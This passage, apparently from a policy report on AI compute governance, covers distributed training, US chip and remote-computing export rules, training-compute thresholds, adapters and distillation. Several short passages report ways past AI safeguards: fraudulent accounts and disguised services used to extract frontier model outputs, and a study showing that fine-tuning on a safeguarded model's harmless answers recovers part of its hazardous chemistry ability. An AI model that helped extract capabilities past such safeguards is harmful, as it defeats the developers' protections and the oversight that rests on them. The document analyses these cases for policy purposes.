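2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps without contacting the others. Site *m* ends with slightly different weights, *θ*ₘ.
3. Each site sends out the difference between its old and new weights. With *M* sites, the average difference is Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ(*θ* − *θ*ₘ).
4. The sites use Δ to update the shared weights *θ*. They usually add momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. Then they start again from the new *θ*.

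With *H* at 500, the sites communicate 1/500th as often as they normally would. Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight sites this way worked as well as exchanging updates at every step. The method also worked when sites dropped out and came back, a situation in which ordinary training works poorly.

Their models were small, with at most 400 million weights. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment with 150 million weights and got a similar but weaker result. Its model caught up with the conventionally trained one only at the end of training, after 88,000 steps, while the original model had caught up by about 64,000. A separate run with computers in three countries showed that the method works outside a laboratory.

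In larger experiments, splitting training across sites made it less efficient. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the loss grows at the same rate, training across 10,000 sites, which no one has tried, would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

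Later methods mostly reduce the size of each exchange. Sites can round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) also divides the weights into groups and sends one group at a time while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. The savings from smaller and less frequent exchanges multiply. In the V3 example, exchanging every 500 batches cuts communication time from 5,000 years to ten, and using 4-bit numbers cuts it to about 15 months. These figures exclude computing time, and researchers have yet to show that such long gaps between exchanges work on a model of that size.

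DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for anything large. In another approach, each computer holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. As models get bigger, the arithmetic grows faster than the data passed between computers, so this approach suits large models better than small ones. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run of this kind on a model with 7.5 billion weights, and suggests that the field is further ahead than many researchers realise.

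Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across many computers. Most of the work is generating the attempts, and a computer can do that alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 machines this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model, so this kind of training also suits the H20.

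### The largest runs compared with frontier models

*Covenant-72B* (March 2026) describes what was then the largest model trained collaboratively over the internet. Anyone could join or leave during the run, and the organisers used automatic scoring to reward useful contributions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, names no larger model of this kind.

The table compares two training runs done over the internet with models that single companies trained in their own data centres. The Covenant figure uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

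| Model | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

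In 2024, training Meta's model used about 630 times as much computing as training INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B came out eight months after Grok 4 and used about a thousandth as much computing. The leading models of early 2026 were probably larger than Grok 4. If the computing used in frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, those models used about 3,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

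Epoch AI found that the computing used in training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, which would close the gap with the frontier in five or six years. The two runs in the table don't fit that trend well. Covenant-72B came 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computing, whereas growth of 20-fold a year would have meant more than 50 times as much. The growth between the two runs was about as fast as the frontier's. Two runs are little evidence, but the earlier growth may have been so fast in large part because the first projects were tiny.

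INTELLECT-1's quality was about normal for the computing it used. Epoch AI rates it close to a small Qwen model from the same period, which Alibaba trained conventionally with a similar amount of computing. *Covenant-72B* likewise reports results competitive with conventionally trained models of similar scale. INTELLECT-1 did lose 16% of its time to communication, because its computers spent seven minutes exchanging updates after every 38 minutes of work. The internet runs are therefore far behind mainly because they have so few chips.

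To estimate how many chips projects that train AI on pooled computers might get, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. At its peak speed, Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth won't be the main obstacle to pooled training, but that such projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

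That forecast is about recruiting strangers, which a government or a large Chinese cloud company would not need to do. Either could connect its own data centres by fibre and use DiLoCo where the links were poor. Its problem would be buying as many weak chips as the formula requires. Even with no loss of utilisation, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, which is two-thirds of the number Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2024.

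### The supercomputer definition of October 2022

Regulators anticipated some of this with aggregation rules. Alongside its first chip limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and the space is about that of 400 server racks. Like the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, the definition rates a whole computer, but it adds up all the chips in the space, including those in clusters, which the earlier limits left out.

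An exporter who knows that certain goods are for such a machine in China needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses. The rule covers weaker chips as well as advanced ones, because the goods covered in 2022 included the lower category that BIS otherwise left unrestricted for China. About 3,300 L20s or 4,500 H20s reach 200 petaflops, and either number fits easily into the space. By TPP, 4,500 H20s equal only about 680 H100s, so on paper the rule can stop modest clusters of otherwise permitted chips.

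In practice the rule depends on the exporter knowing about the cluster. Nvidia sells largely through server makers and distributors, who may not know how a Chinese cloud company will arrange its machines. BIS expected only five extra licence applications a year from this rule and a similar one for chip factories, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on the chips themselves.

The limit on space is also a weakness. A computer in 1990 had to be compact to be fast, but an operator today can put half its chips in another building with little loss of performance, as Epoch AI's fibre plan shows. The choice of arithmetic is another weakness, because AI developers mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A designer could cut a chip's 64-bit and 32-bit speed, as Nvidia did with the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, without making it much worse for AI.

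### The data-centre limit of November 2026

BIS's 12 million TPP limit on remote computing for companies based in China and other restricted countries applies however much space the chips occupy. National Law Review converts this into hardware:

| Hardware | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 |
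| GB200 NVL72 rack | 5 |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million H800 hours. The same work would take about five months on 757 H100s, the most the limit allows. Training Grok 4 on those chips would take more than 50 years at 40% utilisation. The limit therefore rules out frontier training but not a repeat of the best Chinese model of 2024.

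The rule counts "linked data centers" together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over physical or digital connections. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta would exceed the limit if the two sites work as one. The definition does not mention distance or connection speed, so it could cover sites that exchange updates only once an hour, as in DiLoCo.

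How the rule applies is less clear when no single company can see the total. If a customer rents from several unrelated operators, each operator knows only its own share. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in one building would together exceed the limit, though each is well under it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for these customers separate from the rest.

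An older control can apply to smaller amounts. BIS now says that since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. On that reading, a Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a foreign data centre is covered, even though those 600 chips total less than 12 million TPP. The claim surprised many in the industry. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity was not an export.

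The change of position may be challenged in court. BIS had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law allows everything in the rule. Operators have little time to wait for an answer, because data centres that already provide restricted companies with a "significant" volume of computing (the rule does not define the term) need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

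The rule has two explicit gaps. Operators may provide any amount of computing for systems that only recommend products or content, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule also excludes data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without triggering this control.

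### Clusters of permitted chips

The November rule counts only chips and equipment already on the control list, as both Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and WilmerHale describe it, so a permitted chip appears to count as zero. Ten thousand L20s in a Malaysian data centre would add nothing to the total, although at the utilisation assumed earlier they could do the work of about 755 H100s, almost exactly the limit.

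This omission matters less than it seems, because a Chinese company can generally import L20s and has little reason to rent them abroad. If it puts 10,000 of them in one building in China, they come to about three times the 2022 supercomputer threshold, and an exporter who knows about the plan needs a licence. If it splits them evenly among four distant buildings, each building stays below the threshold. Neither rule adds up permitted chips across several sites, because the 2022 definition counts chips only within one space and the 2026 rule, which does count linked sites, covers only controlled chips.

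BIS could close that gap by counting every chip at every linked site, but it would need records from ordinary data centres across China, which it cannot inspect. It has found it easier to restrict the chip. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

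## Model weights: training limits, partial models and copying through outputs

Unlike a chip, a trained model has no datasheet specification that can be checked against an export limit, because its abilities vary from task to task and appear only in use. Lawmakers have therefore mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model.

The usual estimate of training compute, applied earlier to Covenant-72B, is six operations per weight for each token of training text. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count.

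A developer sets its computing budget before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a rule will apply. An inspector who has only the finished file can count the model's weights but cannot tell how much text it was trained on. To work out how much computing was used, the inspector needs records from the developer or the data centre.

### The American export entry

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export control entry, 4E091, for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more (BIS, 2025). Sending these weights abroad required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could store them in most of the world without a licence if they met security standards. BIS chose 10²⁶ because weaker models were already in use around the world and available from foreign developers,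 so controlling them would have achieved little.

The rule exempted all published weights. BIS knew of no published model above 10²⁶ and judged that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger model.

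Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, counted towards the 10²⁶ operations, but collecting and curating data did not. A published model stayed outside the control if a company added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. For models made abroad with controlled chips, fine-tuning or compressing a controlled model did not release it from control, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

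*The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, argues that the exemption for published weights undermined the control. It concedes, however, that nobody can recall published weights and that free-speech law makes restricting publication difficult. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) doubted that BIS could enforce its claim over models trained abroad, because foreign developers might not know of the claim or might reject it. The law firm also expected BIS to raise the threshold over time.

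Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). The rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that limits remote computing, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS never enforced the entry, so there is no record of how developers would have responded.

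### Limits in Europe, California and New York

Three other laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. None of them bans a model for exceeding the limit.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if the company's additional training used more than a third of the original's compute.

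California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes computing used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law does not mention distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

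New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought its main definitions close to California's, including the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

A developer gains much less by staying below these limits than it would have by avoiding an export ban. It avoids paperwork and some legal risk, so *V* in the earlier inequality is small. A large company is unlikely to weaken its best model for that, but a smaller one might plan a training run to end just under a limit.

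### Less training, more computing at run time

None of these limits counts the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer can train a smaller model and have it reason for longer, or have it attempt each problem many times and pick the best.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues let small models generate up to 512 candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems, while a separate model scored the steps and guided the search. With this help, a Llama model with 3 billion weights solved about 76% of a standard set of 500 problems, compared with about 71% for Llama 3.1 405B answering once. The small model's own training had used less than a hundredth as much compute as the larger model's.

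The small model did better than the large one on these problems, but the comparison favoured the small model because the large one did not get the same search and the model that scored the steps also needed training. Mathematics also suits the method because a scorer can often recognise a good step. Generating 512 answers does not help if the model lacks a fact needed to answer the question.

The compute needed to generate many answers per question depends on how many questions the user has. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU limit. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, so generating 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Doing this for a million questions takes 0.2% of the training compute, but doing it for a billion takes more than twice the training compute. The method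 therefore needs little compute for a laboratory or weapons programme with a few hard problems, but a lot for a company serving the public.

### Modifying an existing model

Reinforcement learning has made modification much more powerful. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The company reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 H800 hours. That is 5% of the 2.8 million hours it had spent on V3.

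The improvement was disproportionately large for the cost. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, V3 averaged 39% and R1 averaged 80%, close to the 79% of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72% and o1 scored 76%. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much DeepSeek saved.

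DeepSeek modified its own model, so a cumulative count would include both stages. But V3's weights are public, so another company could have done similar work on them. Using 5% of the original compute, that company would be far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifications.

Modifying a weaker model does not always bring it level with a stronger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025. They used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and hacking skills, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 in both fields, though it was slightly better at biology than other models with published weights. The researchers worked for OpenAI, which wanted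 to release the model, but they also had more skill and computing power than most outsiders would.

The two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning seems to work best when a model already has the knowledge it needs and a computer can check its answers. Mathematics meets both conditions more often than laboratory biology does.

### Releasing a model in parts

A developer can also publish something less than a complete model. The commonest example is an adapter, a small set of numbers that changes the behaviour of a larger model. In the LoRA method, a developer leaves each large table of weights, *W*, unchanged and learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

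New weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is useless on its own, but anyone with the base model can combine the two in minutes.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an American AI company, compared adapters with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters matched ordinary fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at a width of one. They also matched it on small and medium-sized sets of examples but fell behind on very large ones. An adapter can therefore hold most of what a company is likely to add to a finished model, but it cannot replace the original training.

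Developers have also published weight differences, which are the modified weights minus the original ones. In 2023 Vicuna's developers released the chatbot this way because Meta's licence did not let them redistribute LLaMA, the model it was built on. Users who had LLaMA added the difference to its weights to get Vicuna. The Vicuna release is the closest software counterpart to an unfinished receiver, and its finishing cost, *F*, was close to zero.

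Under the laws described above, the legal status of such a file depends on whether the count includes the base model. A cumulative count treats an adapter for a 10²⁶ model like the complete modified model, while counting only the adapter's own training would make it negligible. A regulator could ask, as in ATF's "readily" test, how much work it takes to turn the file into a working model. Most adapters would need almost none if the base model is public.

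Separately trained modules are harder to classify. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in July 2025, lets several organisations train parts of one model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model with 7 billion weights and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its private text while the public part stays fixed. The developers then join the experts and add a router that selects which of them process each token. The experts need no joint training, and an organisation can later withdraw its expert.

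The developers tested a combined model with 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. It scored 41% better on average than the public model alone and about 10% better than earlier methods of merging models. It also beat a model of the same general design that they had trained with the same amount of compute on all the data together, so training separately did not measurably reduce performance at this scale.

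The public model took about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a two-thousandth of California's threshold of 10²⁶, and nobody has shown that modules trained this way can be combined into a leading model. If they could, five companies might each spend 3 × 10²⁵ operations on modules for a shared system. The total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, but no single company would have trained a model above the threshold. California's definition counts changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, and it is unclear how that would apply to five developers working in parallel.

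The work on unextractable models mentioned earlier takes the division further. Participants train and run a model together, but none of them ever holds all the weights. An export rule written for a file that crosses a border would be hard to apply to such a model.

### How much distillation can copy

To distill a model, a developer needs only its answers. The January 2025 rule did not restrict access through an application programming interface (API), through which software sends questions to a model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues more generally that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's abilities without having its weights.

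The rule did try to stop someone from copying the file itself through such a channel. According to AGORA, data centres had to identify any interface fast enough to leak the weights in six months or less, and restrict it to a narrow, secured API. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second. Distillation needs far less data. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, including R1's answers. At an assumed 20 kilobytes each, these samples would total 16 gigabytes, less than 2% of a terabyte.

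DeepSeek reported the results in January 2025. It fine-tuned published Qwen and Llama models on the samples, without reinforcement learning. To see how much distillation had contributed, it also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone. A few days later, Muennighoff and colleagues published *s1* (2025), in which they fine-tuned another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. They also made the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped early.

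| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, s1 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

The distilled models came close to R1 in mathematics but were further behind in science, where answers depend more on knowledge. The s1 model beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored 14 points lower in science. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points. Both teams started from a capable base model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Their experiments show that distillation can cheaply bring out reasoning ability in such a model, but they don't show that 1,000 examples can create that ability in a model that lacks it.

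In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained many pairs of models to find out when distillation saves compute. Distillation saved compute when the larger model, called the teacher, already existed or would serve several students. If a developer had to train the teacher for a single student, ordinary training usually used compute better. A developer who distills a model therefore saves money largely because someone else has paid to train the teacher.

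Safeguards on a model may not prevent others from copying its dangerous skills through its outputs. Kaunismaa and colleagues, in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), fine-tuned open-weight models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, which its filters did not block. In tests on hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and a frontier model without safeguards.

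### Accusations of large-scale distillation

In February 2026, three American laboratories described attempts to distil their models. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and collected outputs through disguised third-party services. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's full reasoning, but did not name the company responsible.

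Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

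The three companies did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about Anthropic's claims. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation. It wrote that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. It denied deliberately adding synthetic data in the final phase of V3's main training.

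The accusers have a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check the attribution because the logs have not been released. Outsiders also cannot tell from the numbers how much the copying helped. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text that V3 trained on. The s1 experiment suggests that even a small amount of good reasoning data can matter. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for a company of its size, and it may have used them to test or grade its own models as well as to train them.

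The US government has sided with the laboratories. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to identify foreign companies that extract the capabilities of closed American models and allow sanctions against them.

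Such measures resemble action against smuggling more than a threshold on training compute, because they depend on detecting false accounts and proving who was behind them. Laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

### Counting a model's ancestors

An aggregation rule for models would add up the compute of everything that contributed to the final product:

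Lineage compute = *C*ₒ + *C*ᵦ + *C*ₛ + *C*ₜ

Here *C*ₒ is the computing used for the developer's own latest training, *C*ᵦ for training the base model, *C*ₛ for generating synthetic data, and *C*ₜ for training the teacher model that produced that data.

For the 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1, *C*ᵦ is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, *C*ₒ is about 1.6 × 10²¹, less than a two-thousandth of *C*ᵦ. Generating the samples took even fewer operations. R1's own training adds about 3.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 7 × 10²⁴. The model could therefore count as a trivial project or as one close to the EU limit, depending almost entirely on which ancestors the rule includes.

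California's law includes *C*ₒ and *C*ᵦ. The EU's count also includes *C*ₛ, but the act does not mention *C*ₜ. Leaving out the teacher can leave most of the compute uncounted. The 3-billion-weight Llama model in the run-time experiment took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations to train, but Meta had cut it down from an 8-billion-weight model and trained it on the outputs of that model and a 70-billion-weight one. Including the compute used to train those two models raises the total about 40-fold.

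Counting every teacher model's training in full toward its student's total would cover far too many models. A small translation model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would legally become a frontier model itself. Almost every new model has also learned something from earlier ones, because the web now contains so much AI-written text. The $5 million minimum in New York's 2025 text was a sensible way to avoid this problem, although the s1 team needed only seven H100 hours, which cost far less than that.

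The EU's one-third test has a different weakness, because small modifications can accumulate. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last model has 2.9 times the compute of the first. None of the four passes the one-third mark if each compares the compute it added only with that of the model it received.

All these counts also depend on disclosure. Suppose a company modifies a published model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and the original developer won't reveal how much text it was trained on. Training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU limit, if the developer used 15 trillion tokens, but 2.4 × 10²⁵, far above the limit, if it used 40 trillion. The Commission's guidelines let the company use a third of the relevant legal threshold in place of a third of the unknown total. The company then has a number it can apply, but the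 total compute used across the model's lineage remains unknown.

Companies can also conceal which base model they used. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor announced its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user found the name in an identifier that the software exposed. Cursor then confirmed it and said that about a quarter of the final model's compute had come from the base. Kimi's weights were public and Cursor had permission to use them, so it had little reason to hide the connection. A company that had distilled a rival's model against the rival's terms would have much more reason to hide it, and its product might not contain an identifier that names the source.

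### Training compute as a first filter

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, because researchers have found that models of a given design generally improve with more compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue more narrowly that regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then rely on tests of what those models can do.

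The measure has advantages for that purpose. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100 hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour, so the threshold excludes universities, hobbyists and nearly all start-ups without anyone having to test their models. It also applies before training ends, when a developer can still add safeguards.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A widely cited estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere is that the compute needed for language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations when BIS wrote its rule in January 2025 would have taken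 only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ when BIS removed the rule.

More compute does not reliably mean a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in August 2025 than for GPT-4.5 that February, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had moved much of its effort from the main training run to reinforcement learning. A compute limit can also miss specialised models, since one trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous at a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations. The American executive order of October 2023, since repealed, set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data.

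A low threshold covers more of these models but also many ordinary ones. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A high threshold mainly covers the leading laboratories and misses developers who reproduce their work a year later with less compute.

Legislators have added ways to correct the training limit. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk based on its abilities, its number of users and other criteria, and the developer of a model above the limit can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Designation can cover a small model that has become capable through distillation or reinforcement learning, but usually only after someone has tested it. If the developer has already published the weights, the Commission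 can still impose duties on the developer, but it cannot recall the copies.

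## Where computing hardware differs from guns and other goods

Chips are easier to restrict than published weights, because a government can stop a chip from leaving a port and nobody can make another without a factory. By contrast, one person with a workshop can make a gun receiver. How far the history of guns, centrifuges or drug precursors applies to computing depends on which features the goods share.

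| | Finishing step | Units needed | Makers | Traces of use | Useful life | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun receiver | Minutes to hours, common tools | One | Thousands, plus people at home | None until police recover the gun | Decades | One at a time |
| 1990s supercomputer | Skilled staff linking ordinary computers | One, or dozens of ordinary computers | Few for whole machines, many for processors | Few | A few years | No |
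| Centrifuge equipment | Years of work by a state | Thousands of centrifuges | Few for whole machines, many for components | Some, but states have hidden plants | Decades | Slowly, from drawings |
| Fentanyl precursor | A small illegal laboratory | A few kilograms | Many | Few | Not a limit | No |
| AI chip | A factory costing billions of dollars | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | One to three at most stages | Heavy power demand in large clusters | A few years | No |
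| Model weights | None for a complete copy | One | A few frontier developers | Almost none for copying | Months to a few years | Almost free |

AI chips most resemble centrifuge equipment. Both take an industrial programme to produce, and a buyer needs thousands of them. But chips become outdated much faster. In the 2020s Iran was still running centrifuges based on a design that A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco in the 1970s, while a chip from even five years ago is far behind the best.

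### What it costs to finish a chip

In April 2024 TSMC said its three planned factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Construction of the first began in 2021, and volume production started in late 2024, after a delay that TSMC blamed on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. Other experienced chipmakers have failed to keep up with TSMC. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because of the cost, and Intel's manufacturing business lost about $13 billion in 2024 while trying to catch up.

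The cost per chip is much lower. If a $22 billion factory processes 25,000 wafers a month for five years, it adds about $15,000 to the cost of each wafer. With 60 good processor dies per wafer, that is about $240 per die, a small part of the price of an AI chip. The finishing cost, *F* in the earlier inequality, therefore deters a company that wants a few thousand chips much more than a government that wants millions.

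Packaging takes less money but considerable skill. The base under the dies and memory has much finer wiring than a circuit board. Each HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, and one faulty part can ruin the whole package. If each of the ten parts in Huawei's Ascend 910C attaches correctly 99% of the time, about 90% of the packages work (0.99¹⁰). At 95%, about 60% do. Even Nvidia and TSMC had trouble in 2024, when a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chips lowered yields and delayed the chips. Trade reports traced the problem to parts of the package that expanded differently as they heated up.

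Several companies can package chips, and Huawei has had Ascend chips packaged in China. Under the "readily" test that the Supreme Court upheld in *VanDerStok*, a finished die is fairly close to a finished chip, while a blank wafer is nowhere near one. The Huawei dies mattered so much because TSMC had already done the hardest part.

### How few companies make the parts

More than 15,000 businesses and individuals hold federal licences to manufacture guns in the United States, and hobbyists don't need a licence. The AI chip supply chain has far fewer producers. The foundry and HBM shares below are mid-2025 estimates from the market research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint Research.

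| Stage | Largest company | Its share | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | None |
| All lithography | ASML | More than 80% of sales | Nikon, Canon |
| Foundry work | TSMC | About 70% of revenue | Samsung (7%), SMIC (5%) |
| HBM | SK Hynix | 62% of shipments | Micron (21%), Samsung (17%) |

The foundry figure covers chips of every kind. TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher, at around 90% by most estimates.

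There are few enough companies for regulators to supervise, but Micron is the only American one in the table. Washington therefore depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, or on its claim to control foreign products made with American technology. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act shows how contentious that claim can be. Concentration also means that a single mistake can do more damage than any one gun dealer could. By the estimates given earlier, one customer obtained nearly three million dies for Huawei from one foundry.

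### Large clusters and old chips

Training a frontier model takes many AI chips, whereas one ghost gun is enough for a murder. xAI trained Grok 4 at its Memphis data centre, which had about 200,000 chips in 2025. That November, Epoch AI expected five American data centres to reach a gigawatt each during 2026. A gigawatt can run about 414,000 chips, assuming GB200 racks that each hold 72 chips and draw 145 kilowatts, plus 20% for cooling and other equipment.

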